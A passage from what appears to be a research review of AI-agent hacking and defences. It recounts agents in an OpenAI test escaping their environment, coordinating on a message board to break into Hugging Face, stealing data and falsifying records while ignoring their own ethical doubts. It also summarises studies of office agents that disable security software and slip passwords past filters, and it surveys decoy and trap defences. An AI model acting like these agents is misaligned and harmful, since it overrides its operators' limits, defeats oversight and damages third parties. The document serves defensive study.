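Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. Most of them did not advance the attack. The company says the attacker tried many approaches that failed, switched channels when blocked, and repeatedly returned to earlier leads. The daily counts below come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The hourly rates account for partial first and last days, since the record runs from 02:28 on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13.

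| Date | Main activity | Recovered actions | Actions per hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 9 | Leaving the test environment, setting up outside it | 3,779 | 180 |
| July 10 | Reconnaissance | 1,135 | 50 |
| July 11 | Breaking in and spreading | 7,677 | 320 |
| July 12 | Internal network and source code | 3,892 | 160 |
| July 13 | Copying data, keeping access, cleaning up | 1,130 | 80 |

These figures don't give a failure rate for the attack. Anzenna's *the agent was cheating on a test* reports that 4,914 of the actions took place in the first two days, before the agents had touched Hugging Face's systems. The number of clusters doesn't give the number of different ideas either, since the same idea tried on two days could end up in two clusters.

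Going back to earlier leads is ambiguous too. An agent that retries a failed lead only because it once looked promising is perseverating or looping, but one that retries it after gaining relevant new information or access is making good use of what it has learned. The attackers' access kept growing, so some old leads must have become worth retrying. The published totals don't separate these useful retries from perseveration or looping.

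The message board is better evidence that the agents searched widely. Before the attack, they were trying three broad ways to get a pass on impossible tasks, while also trying to get better internet access and to solve some tasks properly. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while that coordinator was active. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

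The agents could also drop an idea when the evidence went against it. Several tried to explain why their working environments occasionally restarted, and an early theory was that memory was running short. Other agents then reported restarts with plenty of memory free, and the theory lost support. Another agent tried to force a restart and never came back. Within ten minutes others were warning everyone not to repeat the experiment, and the group became much more cautious.

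Sharing results made it useful for agents near the end of their budgets to explore. An agent working alone should run its risky experiments early, because it can't use what it learns on its last step. On the board, coordinators looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and persuaded them to run experiments that could ruin their own chances, since hundreds of others could use the results. One coordinator also learned from a file of findings left by its predecessor that it needn't repeat one line of enquiry. Many of the agents in the long tasks described earlier didn't use their own records this way.

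By the afternoon of July 11, most agents on the board had converged on attacking Hugging Face, but they kept trying many different ways to do it.

### What agents did after an obstacle

OpenAI had unintentionally tested what happens when a defender closes a route that worked. In May, agents in training had begun leaving notes for one another on the same server. In early July, agents gained control of the server and overloaded it. OpenAI then took it offline, replaced it with a clean copy, and blocked the routes they had used. Testing resumed on July 7. By the afternoon of July 8, agents were exchanging messages on the new server by a different method. That evening another agent, unaware of those messages, set up what became the main board.

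The agents changed their method and carried no record over from the earlier runs, so this isn't perseveration in the usual sense. They may have carried over a tendency from training. OpenAI found that its training had in rare cases rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate, and it thinks this made them more likely to come up with the idea of a message board. But the server was one of the few things they could reach, so agents without that training might have used it the same way. In either case, blocking the old routes delayed the strategy by only a day or so once testing resumed.

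The transcripts also show how three agents responded when a method that had worked stopped working. When Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials on July 13, one agent posted that its credential was invalid and that this line of work was dead. A second took an error message to mean that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. A third found that its access to another service had expired, considered ways to renew it, and also waited. Waiting is sensible if most outages are temporary. Three excerpts are too few to tell which response was typical, and nobody has published a count.

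Warnings seem to have had little effect. Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some raised ethical doubts, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent refused to take part. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, which draws on more than 80,000 pieces of recovered attack material, reports that agents ignored clear signs from Hugging Face that the data they were taking was sensitive.

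Standard models doing office work can persist in the same way. *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, a 2026 study by the AI security company Irregular, gave agents routine jobs at a simulated company. Their instructions did not mention security or hacking.

| Assignment | Obstacle | What the agents did next |
|---|---|---|
| Find information in an internal wiki | The wiki denied access to a document | Bypassed the access controls and retrieved it |
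| Download a file, which was in fact malware | Security software blocked the download | Tried to switch the software off, failed, found an administrator's password, and then succeeded |
| Draft a social media post that a malicious user wanted to contain passwords | A filter blocked the post | Disguised a password so that the filter missed it |

These agents kept pursuing the same goal but changed their methods. For example, after the backup agent in the second case was blocked from downloading one file, it responded to each failure with a stronger measure and eventually disabled the security software. An agent in an action loop would have kept requesting the same download, which would have been easy to spot and harmless.

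Irregular names four conditions that contributed to the behaviour: tools that let an agent do almost anything, instructions that encouraged it to finish, obstacles that prompted investigation, and agents that put pressure on each other. The instructions included common phrases telling the agent to analyse errors and find a way to proceed. In the wiki case, a lead agent wouldn't accept denied access as a reason for failure, and the agent under it then resorted to hacking. It is uncertain how much each condition contributed, and Irregular gives the frequency of such behaviour only as "a meaningful fraction of runs". But the study shows that this kind of persistence doesn't require an impossible hacking test or an experimental model.

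### Why activity fell after July 11

The number of recovered actions per hour halved on July 12 and again on July 13. The agents were finding very little at Hugging Face that helped with the test, so the marginal value theorem may explain the decline.

Some agents do appear to have left for this reason. The coordinator that had handed out so many assignments had other agents check whether Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test itself. They found no link, and the coordinator then seemed to stop pursuing the attack. By July 13, some of the remaining agents had gone back to attacking OpenAI's software server, as a forager might return to a patch it had left.

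But many agents probably didn't choose to stop. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. The agents came from two batches with different starting times and hadn't been discussing a shared deadline, so an outside process probably ended their runs. Activity would have fallen sharply even if every surviving agent had stayed active. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13, which makes the last day's figures even harder to interpret.

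A proper test would follow only the agents whose runs continued after 01:30, and would stop at the lockout. It would also need a measure of yield, and the choice of measure could reverse the result. Early on July 12, agents were reaching much more of Hugging Face's infrastructure, so if yield means access, an agent that left that morning left too early. But the attack had produced almost no clues about the scorer from the start, so if yield means clues, the same agent left too late.

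The average yield elsewhere is just as uncertain. The other projects had reached some technical milestones, but Wijk and colleagues never saw the board succeed in swapping a target program for an easier one or in erasing past records, which were two of its main aims. If every patch yields almost nothing, the theorem gives little reason to prefer one over another.

### Unusual agents and an incomplete record

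The agents on the board were far from a random sample. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed there were among the 198 that no model has ever solved, which make up only 22% of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Agents that could solve their task had much less reason to look for other agents. For those that couldn't, the intended approach earned no credit, so under any reasonable rule they would have tried something else. Their wide search therefore doesn't show that they would have explored as much if a mediocre approach had been earning partial credit, as it was when GPT-5 got stuck in the search tasks with early traps.

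About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also let some agents do far more reasoning than its public products allow, and agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to end up on the board. A different model with a lower reasoning limit might have given up or never found the other agents.

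The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because the 533 agents shared information. They read the same messages, and some followed the same coordinators, so their decisions weren't 533 independent observations. The board removed the isolation that had made splitting a budget useful in the experiments by JafariRaviz and colleagues. It let agents build on one another's discoveries, but also made it easier for all of them to commit to the same branch.

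The transcripts are also incomplete. Wijk and colleagues believe they have a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from July 7 to July 13. But they found most of their transcripts by searching for agents that had interacted with the board, so the transcripts provide little evidence about the tens of thousands that never did. The times of individual actions were reconstructed. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified small parts of the record, though as far as the investigators could tell, they did so only as tests.

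There was also far too much material for the three investigators to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search and summarise it. These agents made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The classification of motives is among the results that nobody checked in detail, so the broad pattern of agents moving to the attack is better established than their reasons for doing so.

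Hugging Face's logs are incomplete in a different way, evidently capturing only a small part of what the agents did. If 700 agents took 17,600 actions, each took only about 25 on average, yet their transcripts often run to millions of tokens. The published counts also don't attribute actions to individual agents, so they can't show whether any one agent kept repeating itself.

### Missed signals and detection

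OpenAI had several chances to notice the behaviour before July 8. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the first message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert because something was probing the research network. Staff traced the probing to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the software server as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run.

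The server failed under the agents' traffic late on July 4. Investigators found the next day that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI repaired the server and restarted its cybersecurity tests two days later. The people responsible for detecting and responding to incidents hadn't understood that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. OpenAI now says some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says the system it has since deployed to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

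Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its automated system, which uses language models to pick out real threats from security records, flagged the intrusion by connecting several signals. The company locked the agents out on July 13 and announced the attack on July 16, still not knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity on its own systems until July 19, and it linked that activity to the attack on July 20.

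Hugging Face could have reacted sooner. The attack took place over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerting so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* says Hugging Face made the common mistake of ignoring alerts from its own defences.

Before the break-in, the agents drew attention at OpenAI through the breadth and volume of their activity, when they probed a network in June and overloaded a server in July. An agent that repeated one quiet, successful action might have escaped notice for longer. But the failed attempts also made the important actions harder to find. Hugging Face had to connect thousands of weak signals across several systems while the agents were still trying new paths, and it needed its own AI agents to reconstruct what had happened in hours instead of days.

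## How much a tendency to repeat would let a defender predict

If agents reliably went back to whatever had worked before, a defender could pick one place and wait there. The argument for doing this has four steps:

1. Agents repeat what worked.
2. The defender knows what worked.
3. The defender can therefore watch that route or close it.
4. Doing so catches the agent or delays it.

The first step holds for some agents but not others. In Ye's tool test, many DeepSeek agents kept returning to a dead tool group, while GPT-5.5 usually kept using several groups. The later steps can fail even when the first one holds.

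### A calculation with assumed numbers

Suppose an agent can take any of 20 routes into a system and the defender can watch only one. (These numbers and those below are illustrative assumptions.) If the agent chooses at random, the defender catches it 5% of the time. If the agent instead reuses its last successful route with probability 0.6 and otherwise picks one of the other 19 at random, a defender who watches the last successful route catches it 60% of the time.

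All of this gain depends on the second step. A defender who knows that the agent repeats itself, but has to guess which route it last used, catches it with probability

1/20 × 0.6 + 19/20 × 0.4/19 = 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05,

which is no better than against a random agent. If the defender identifies the right route half the time, the figure is about 31%.

If five independent agents have the same habit, the chance that at least one avoids the watched route is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, so a defender who has to stop every agent will usually fail. But the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%, compared with 23% if the agents chose routes at random. The habit is therefore much more useful for detecting the group than for keeping every agent out. Detection may be enough if the defender can then lock out the whole group, as Hugging Face eventually did.

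Real agents may not choose independently. If all five copied one agent's choice, the watcher would catch all of them 60% of the time and none the other 40%. The calculation also covers only one move. If an agent gets in by another route, that route becomes its latest success, and the defender has to notice this before predicting the next move.

### Knowing whose habits apply

An operator can read its own agent's transcript, so it can usually find out which strategies worked. The target of an attack sees only the requests and commands that reach its systems, and may not know which model is sending them. If it doesn't, it can't look up how often that model repeats a strategy that worked.

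Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built fake services that help to identify an attacking agent's model and harness. One service releases credentials only after the agent has written a record of the change it wants to make, and the wording helps to identify the model. Another holds a request open to measure how long the harness waits before timing out. The method picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time, and the right harness out of four 92% of the time. When the researchers told six of the models to give a false name, the models' writing still helped to identify them.

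The method needs samples from each candidate model, so it could fail on a new or privately modified model. Identifying the model correctly also helps only if somebody has already measured how it behaves in a similar harness and with similar instructions.

### Closing the route instead of watching it

A defender who closes a route doesn't need to catch the agent there, but the agent may find another way in. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, had AI attackers and defenders take turns on five pieces of software with flaws that weren't public. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code and the attacker then responded.

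That result understates how well closing routes works, because the attacker also won whenever a repair broke the program or failed to build. The researchers reviewed only five rounds in detail. In one, the repair stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the new code and got round it. They also examined 524 intervals between code changes in which the original attack no longer worked, and found that another attack worked in 92 of them (18%). Some of those intervals came from unfinished repairs.

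The attackers could read each repair, so they knew the route had changed. The experiment therefore doesn't show how long an agent would keep trying a closed route if it had to discover the change itself. Perseveration would help the defender most in that case.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out when repeated repair is enough. Suppose there are N possible attacks, and in each round the defender has at least a probability ε of discovering any given one that is still open. If every repair works and no later change undoes it, the chance that anything remains open after t rounds is at most

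N × (1 − ε)ᵗ.

With 20 routes and an assumed ε of 0.1, the defender needs 57 rounds to be 95% sure of having closed them all. If new attacks keep becoming possible, for instance because the system gains new tools, the defender can eventually close any particular route but may never have all of them closed at once.

A repetitive attacker could slow this process. A defender who learns about routes only by seeing agents use them will learn little from an agent that keeps using the same one, and the other 19 will stay open.

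### When the agent learns about the watcher

Once the agent knows the defender is watching its old route, the two are playing a guessing game. The agent picks a route, the defender picks one to watch, and the defender wins if the routes match.

If the agent cuts its use of the old route from 60% to 30%, a defender watching that route catches it only 30% of the time. If the agent avoids the route altogether, a defender who stays there never catches it. If it chooses evenly among the other 19 routes, a defender who moves to one of them has a 1/19 chance of catching it, or 5.3%. The agent can lower that slightly, to 5%, by using all 20 routes equally often. It can't go lower, because a defender who picks a route at random has a 5% chance of catching it whatever it does. If both sides reason well, the defender's chance of catching the agent therefore falls from 60% to 5%.

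This result assumes that all routes are equally good for the agent. Suppose instead that one route is worth ten times as much as any other, and that the agent gets nothing if caught. If the defender watches the best route 90% of the time, that route's average value to the agent falls to that of an ordinary unwatched route. Watching the best route can therefore remove its advantage even if the defender rarely catches the agent there.

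The agent also needs some way to learn about the watcher. A new agent will know nothing about an earlier one's capture unless the harness, another agent or a person passes on the information. The agents in the July intrusion shared such information through their message board. A prompt can also supply it. Pasquini and colleagues cite an attack agent that correctly identified open-source decoy systems 97% of the time when its prompt listed the telltale signs, and 19% when it didn't. A defender can slow the learning by watching quietly, whereas closing a route gives the agent evidence of the change the next time it tries that route.

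### People against programs that learn their habits

Rock, paper, scissors is a guessing game of this kind with three options. A player who chooses at random can't lose on average, but an opponent can exploit any pattern in the player's choices. In *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, Brockbank and Vul (2021) had students play 300 rounds against one of eight programs. Each program tracked one kind of pattern in the student's moves, predicted the next move, and played the move that would beat it.

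The simplest programs kept only three counts, such as how often the student repeated a move, switched to the one that beats it, or switched to the one that loses to it. Students usually beat these programs, with 17 of 21 and 22 of 26 coming out ahead against the two simplest. The most complex programs kept 27 counts, for example of what a student did after each combination of their last two moves. These programs reliably won, and only 4 of 20 and 4 of 26 students at least broke even against the two most successful.

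One program tracked what students did after a win, a loss or a tie, so it could exploit anyone who repeated winning moves, but on average it broke even. People, at least, could keep an opponent from exploiting a tendency to repeat what worked, but not their more complicated habits.

Even the best programs predicted fairly poorly. On average, they finished about 50 wins ahead after 300 rounds. If a third of the rounds were ties, the program won 125 and lost 75, so it predicted the student's move correctly about 42% of the time, compared with 33% by guessing. Such a small edge adds up over 300 rounds, but a defender may get only a few chances before an intruder does damage.

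### Language models in the same game

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models against the same eight programs and seven that followed fixed rules. GPT OSS 120B, an open-weight model, did worse than random play against the two hardest programs, as people did. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 did slightly better than random against those two.

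The researchers then searched for short programs that could predict each player's next move from the game so far. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the program assigned a probability of about 0.49 to the model's actual move on a typical round, compared with 0.33 for guessing. The model was fairly predictable, but its opponents couldn't take advantage of this, probably in part because each had to learn within a single game, while the researchers fitted their program to a large set of recorded games. A defender with many past records might likewise be able to predict an agent that a defender without them couldn't.

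The programs for people, for both Gemini models and for GPT OSS 120B all included a tendency to repeat earlier choices. A program found for one of the three stronger models worked almost as well for the other two, but only after the researchers refitted its numerical settings to the new model's games, so a defender would still need data on each model.

Older models had more rigid habits. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, found that after a loss, GPT-4o and o1 switched to the move that loses to their previous one more than 70% of the time. Although this habit was to switch rather than repeat, an opponent who knew about it could have won most of the rounds that followed a loss. Six models also played 50-round games against two programs that followed simple rules. People beat both programs, but the models beat one by 4.5 wins on average, lost to the other by 6.4, and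 hardly changed how they played between the two. The newer models in the 2026 experiments adapted much better, though they faced different opponents.

### Game-playing systems beaten by one odd strategy

Some very strong systems have weaknesses that an opponent can exploit repeatedly. According to MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack*, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained simulated stick figures to play games such as football, then trained opponents to beat them. The opponents needed less than 3% of the original players' training time. One opponent, a goalkeeper, won by dropping to the ground and wiggling its legs, which made the striker fall over. After the researchers retrained the original players against this behaviour, the opponents had to use more ordinary tricks such as tripping.

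Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, did the same with KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. Their first opponent tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. After the researchers blocked that trick and retrained the opponent, it learned to make KataGo build a large ring of stones and then fail to protect it from capture. This opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength but lost to human amateurs. The ring trick also worked on other Go programs, and human experts learned to use it.

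Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs to KataGo in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. Training it on positions from the ring attack stopped the original opponent completely, but after some further training that opponent won 92% of games with a slight variation of the attack. Nine rounds of alternating attack and repair produced a version that beat nearly all the attacks it had trained on. A new opponent still won 81% of games against this version at a moderate search setting, although that fell to 4% when KataGo searched eight times as much (*Iterated adversarial training*). The third repair, using a different type of neural network, didn't remove the weakness either.

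These results are encouraging for a defender because they show that a system's weakness can survive determined attempts to remove it. But the opponents found the weaknesses by playing huge numbers of games against a fixed copy of the victim. A defender could do something similar with a model it can download or rent, but not during an intrusion. The flaw in KataGo also involved one type of position, so it doesn't show that strong systems repeat past successes too often.

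### Rehearsing attacks in advance

In February 2026, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues argued in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that defenders should practise against attacking agents of their own. They reasoned that filters and safety training won't stop criminals who run their own models, so defenders need to know in advance how those models will attack. They proposed running attacking agents only in closely monitored copies of real systems, recording the flaws the agents find, and using the records to train agents that can only defend.

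Their attacker wants to make money from many targets and can tolerate failing at most of them. They expect rehearsals to predict which flaws such an attacker is most likely to use. This prediction doesn't depend on agents over-exploiting, since any sensible attacker would choose the flaws that are easiest to find and use.

According to the same paper, though, agents can vary their methods considerably and change strategy when they meet a defence. A rehearsal might therefore show which weaknesses can be exploited without showing which one an attacking agent will try next. The agent used in the rehearsal would also have to resemble the attacker's. An attacker who needs only a few successes among thousands of targets could still profit even if defenders predicted most of the attempts.

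Zhuo and colleagues answer several other objections, including that such agents would be hard to train and that criminals might not adopt AI agents. The second objection is weaker now that investigators have found a real campaign that used DeepSeek. But Zhuo and colleagues don't test whether rehearsed attacks match real ones, so they support their central claim about prediction only by argument.

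### The next action, the kind of action and the moment of giving up

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) comes closest to such a test. Four models each attacked the same deliberately weak server 100 times. The server had a web shop, a remote login with an easy password, and a file server open to anyone.

The exact course of an attack was hard to predict. GPT-4o-mini followed 98 different sequences in 100 runs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite followed 48. The kind of action was easier to predict: GPT-4o-mini attacked the file server first in 82% of runs, while Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4 went for web services first. In runs that succeeded, the first success typically came within 15 to 30 seconds, which leaves a defender little time to act on a prediction.

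The models also differed in how they stopped. The small open model qwen2.5-coder declared the job finished too early in 52 runs, while GPT-4o-mini was still running at the 25-step limit in 23. This difference could help a defender decide how long a delay has to last. *LoopTrap* (2026), which studies ways to keep an agent from finishing, similarly found that which ones work depends on the agent.

Erdem's harness shaped all of these results. The prompt listed the stages of the attack in order, and the harness told a model to move on after three responses in a row that began the same way. That instruction suppressed some of the repetition a defender would want to measure. The models are also old, and each run started afresh, so the experiment couldn't show whether an agent that had succeeded once would use the same route again.

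A defender needs different measurements for each kind of prediction:

| Prediction | What to measure in attacking agents | What to measure in honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| The next action | How often the agent reuses the exact route that last worked | How often they take the same route for legitimate work |
| The kind of action | How often it stays with the same type of target or method | How often they use the same methods on the same systems |
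| The moment of giving up | How many failures or steps it takes before stopping or switching | How long they persist with a difficult task |

Researchers would have to repeat these measurements for each model version and harness, with and without an instruction to vary the approach. Ye stopped DeepSeek from missing new tool groups by adding a single paragraph to the prompt, so a figure measured under one prompt may be useless under another. With a hundred runs, researchers could estimate a reuse rate of 60% to within about 10 percentage points. To detect a fall from 60% to 50% between two versions, they would need nearly 400 runs of each.

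False alarms may be the hardest problem, because honest agents also repeat what works. Suppose one session in 1,000 is hostile, and an alarm for repetition goes off in 60% of hostile sessions and 5% of honest ones. Then 100,000 sessions would produce 60 real alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only about one alarm in 84 would be real. If honest agents repeated themselves as often as hostile ones, the alarm would not help distinguish them. A defender can avoid most false alarms by watching a route that honest agents have no reason to take, which is the idea behind decoys.

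## Defences tested against AI attackers

Several research groups have tried to use AI attackers' behaviour against them, mainly with decoys: false files, passwords or servers that no honest user should need. Some of these defences worked very well, mostly because the agents treated what they read as true. None of the trials measured whether an agent goes back to a route that worked before, so they provide almost no direct evidence on over-exploitation. Only one trial tested an ordinary repair separately from decoys, and all the measurable prevention in that trial came from the repair.

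### False leads, nested folders and loops

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) tested a tool called CHeaT against automated penetration testers, agents that break into systems to find their weaknesses. CHeaT plants text where an intruder is likely to read it, such as log files, hidden comments in web pages, or the greeting a server sends when someone connects. Some of the text hides valuable things or plays them down, for example by claiming that all known flaws have been fixed. Some lures the agent into revealing itself, and some is meant to waste the agent's time, overload it or make it stop.

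The researchers placed 249 messages in 17 kinds of location and showed the results to three agents, each tested with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. On average, the messages had their intended effect in 55% to 68% of cases, depending on the model. However, a false lead counted as a success as soon as the agent added it to its notes, whether or not the attack then failed.

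The researchers also ran full attacks on 11 practice machines, using the agent PentestGPT with GPT-4o. Without the defence, the agent found a way in on 19 of 33 runs. With ten planted items on each machine, it found a way in on none of 33 runs. The paper reports this as a 100% success rate for the defence over 11 machines, but on three of them the agent never found a way in even without the defence.

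Two smaller experiments come closest to testing repetition. In one, PentestGPT found a folder with a promising name that contained 250 more, nested one inside another. It consistently went all the way down over 20 trials. In the other, three files formed a loop, each pointing to the next as the place to find a password. GPT-4o recognised the loop but followed it again to "double check". After three rounds it began to invent hidden files, and after eight it invented passwords.

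The agent in the first experiment followed one branch to its end, much as Qwen2.5-7B did in TreeSearch. The second experiment produced an action loop. In both, the agent was pursuing a promised result it had never obtained, so it wasn't repeating a success. The researchers left both experiments out of their main measurements, so there is no success rate for loops.

The CHeaT paper lists the weaknesses that each of its 15 techniques exploits. Fourteen rely on the agent accepting unverified text, three on its tendency to follow one lead to the end, and two on its limited memory, with some techniques relying on more than one weakness. None relies on the agent repeating something that worked before. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) likewise attributes CHeaT's effect to agents' heavy reliance on the text they observe.

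Limited memory also has some experimental support. The researchers gave PentestGPT a list with one obviously valuable task and kept adding irrelevant ones. After about 60 additions, it picked the right task only about 20% of the time, although the whole list still fitted in the prompt.

An attacker can also learn about the traps. When the researchers gave GPT-4o relevant excerpts from their own paper, the traps' success rate fell only from 84% to 78%. A prompt that described the techniques and told the agent to avoid them cut the rate to 1%, but the agent then rejected 94% of harmless text as well. With the best compromise, a combination of several detectors, 14% of traps still worked and 25% of harmless text was rejected.

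The researchers calculate that ten traps would still catch this last attacker 78% of the time. This assumes each trap works independently, but an agent that spots one may become suspicious of the rest. A forewarned agent can also avoid most traps without rejecting most harmless text. With the same kind of prompt, Llama 3.1 fell for 21% of traps and rejected 29% of harmless text.

To protect ordinary users, CHeaT's design rules forbid renaming their files or planting text that might confuse them. The researchers didn't test with any users whether these rules work. One technique makes file names awkward to type by hand, and a false notice that every flaw has been fixed could mislead an administrator who reads it.

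### Newer models ignored fixed decoys

Decoys like CHeaT's made no difference in a trial with models from 2026. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as attackers on 15 web applications with known flaws, allowing each model up to 200 tool calls per run. The table shows how many applications each model broke into at least once in three runs.

| Attacker | No defence | 13 fixed decoys | Scripted decoy server | Decoy server run by a language model | AgentSnare |
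|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 13 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 11 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

The fixed decoys covered the same six broad tactics as CHeaT. The agents ignored about half of the decoys because these were irrelevant to what the agents were trying at the time, and dropped most of the others after one or two checks. Stronger models probably explain much of the difference from 2025, but the targets and the attacking software had changed too.

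AgentSnare's decoy grows as the agent explores it. When the agent opens a file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model writes one that fits what the agent has seen and hints at something further on. Separate software tracks every invented fact so later answers stay consistent. The researchers trained the small model by simulating an attacker's next moves and choosing the decoys that kept the attacker exploring.

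About half of the attackers' tool calls went to the decoy. That alone probably doesn't explain why Claude Opus 4.6 went from 13 break-ins to none, because more than half of its calls still went elsewhere. The agents also mistook false finds for real ones, and 648 of their 724 claims to have completed the task rested on evidence from the decoy.

Such a decoy keeps supplying what look like new discoveries, so its apparent yield doesn't fall as the marginal value theorem assumes. A forager that followed the theorem perfectly would also stay if it believed the discoveries were real, so staying doesn't by itself show that an agent is overharvesting.

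Wang, Zhao and colleagues also tried an attacker built to look for signs of decoys. It broke into none of the 15 applications, though a smaller share of the claims it submitted rested on decoy evidence (78%, compared with 97% for the ordinary GPT-5.4 attacker). This is a weak test of the objection because the decoy-aware attacker also ran on GPT-5.4, which broke into only three applications even when they were undefended.

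Another responsive decoy was much less effective. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) placed a fake page next to a real one with a database flaw. The fake page adapted its answers to the agent's requests and eventually tried to get the agent to hand over its own access key. Eight attacking agents, each tested with two models, broke in through the real page in 46 of 48 runs without the defence and in 38 of 48 with it. Two of the agents accounted for six of the eight prevented break-ins.

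Break-ins in the runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 fell only from 17 out of 18 to 16. In the cases the researchers examined, these models recognised the fake page as an attempt to steal credentials and refused to cooperate. Small differences are weak evidence with only three runs for each pairing of agent and model, but the result fits the objection that stronger models notice decoys. None of these trials used GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 as the attacker.

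### Sending the attacker to a copy

A decoy placed beside the real target fails if the agent prefers the real target. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that avoids this by redirecting suspected attackers to an isolated copy of the application. Before an attack, a language model reads the application's code, lists the places an intruder is likely to try, and plans false pages and passwords. During the attack, a fixed program monitors each visitor. If a visitor uses a decoy or sends an attack-like request to one of the listed places, the program sends all the visitor's later requests to the copy.

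| Attacker | Applications | Break-ins without the defence | Break-ins with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX | 20 new ones | 15 | 0 |

ARTEX is an attack program that criminals and spies had used in real intrusions, and in these tests it ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Only 31 of its defended runs on the original 40 applications were valid, though the invalid ones that ran produced no break-ins either. The result for Claude is less impressive than it looks because the researchers had developed the defence using Claude's attacks on those 40 applications.

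ARTEX's attacks still worked, but on the copy, for 14 of the 40 applications and 12 of the 20 new ones. The program typically identified ARTEX after five or six requests, in under half a minute. In 28 of 51 valid runs, it did so from an attack-like request to a listed place, which required no false lead. In the other 23, the signal was contact with a decoy or false page. Roh and colleagues didn't test blocking the attackers they had identified, so it is unclear whether moving them to the copy works better than blocking them.

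In 30 of 110 valid runs with decoys, ARTEX presented a planted secret as genuine in its report, and in five of those it also labelled something else a decoy. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs. The researchers had told both attackers to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts.

Roh and colleagues checked whether the defence harmed ordinary visitors. After each of 117 recorded runs with the defence, a harmless program followed the application's links. The defence never sent it to the copy, and treated it as suspicious only twice, both times because an application had broken links. But unlike real users, the program didn't log in, search or upload anything. Anyone wrongly sent to the copy would stay there, because the defence never moves a visitor back.

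The defence is more exposed to large groups of attackers. In the trial it never had to tell visitors apart, but in real use an attacker that changed its identity would be treated as a new visitor. Claude broke into 5 of 40 applications, or 12.5%. If every attempt had that chance, ten independent attempts would give a 74% chance of at least one break-in. The real figure could be much lower, because attackers might get into the same few applications every time and never into the rest.

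A group of agents could also share what it learned about decoys, as the agents in the July intrusion shared other findings. The defender's costs also grow with the number of attackers. Wang, Zhao and colleagues estimate that running AgentSnare on leading commercial models against 32 attackers at once would cost $81 to $485 an hour, which is why they trained a small model to run on the defender's own computer.

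### Larger test networks

Trials on larger networks provide little evidence about distraction. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated company network, which takes 32 steps to take over, and on a simulated industrial control system. A version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the company network test in 6 of 10 attempts and the control system test in 3 of 10. AISI cautions that its evidence doesn't show how models would perform against defended company systems, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

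*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that an attacking agent took over every machine on an undefended network. When a second agent defended the same network, the attacker's success fell to between 0% and 55%. This is good evidence for active defence, but it doesn't show which of the attacker's weaknesses contributed to the drop, if any.

### A working route makes decoys easy to ignore

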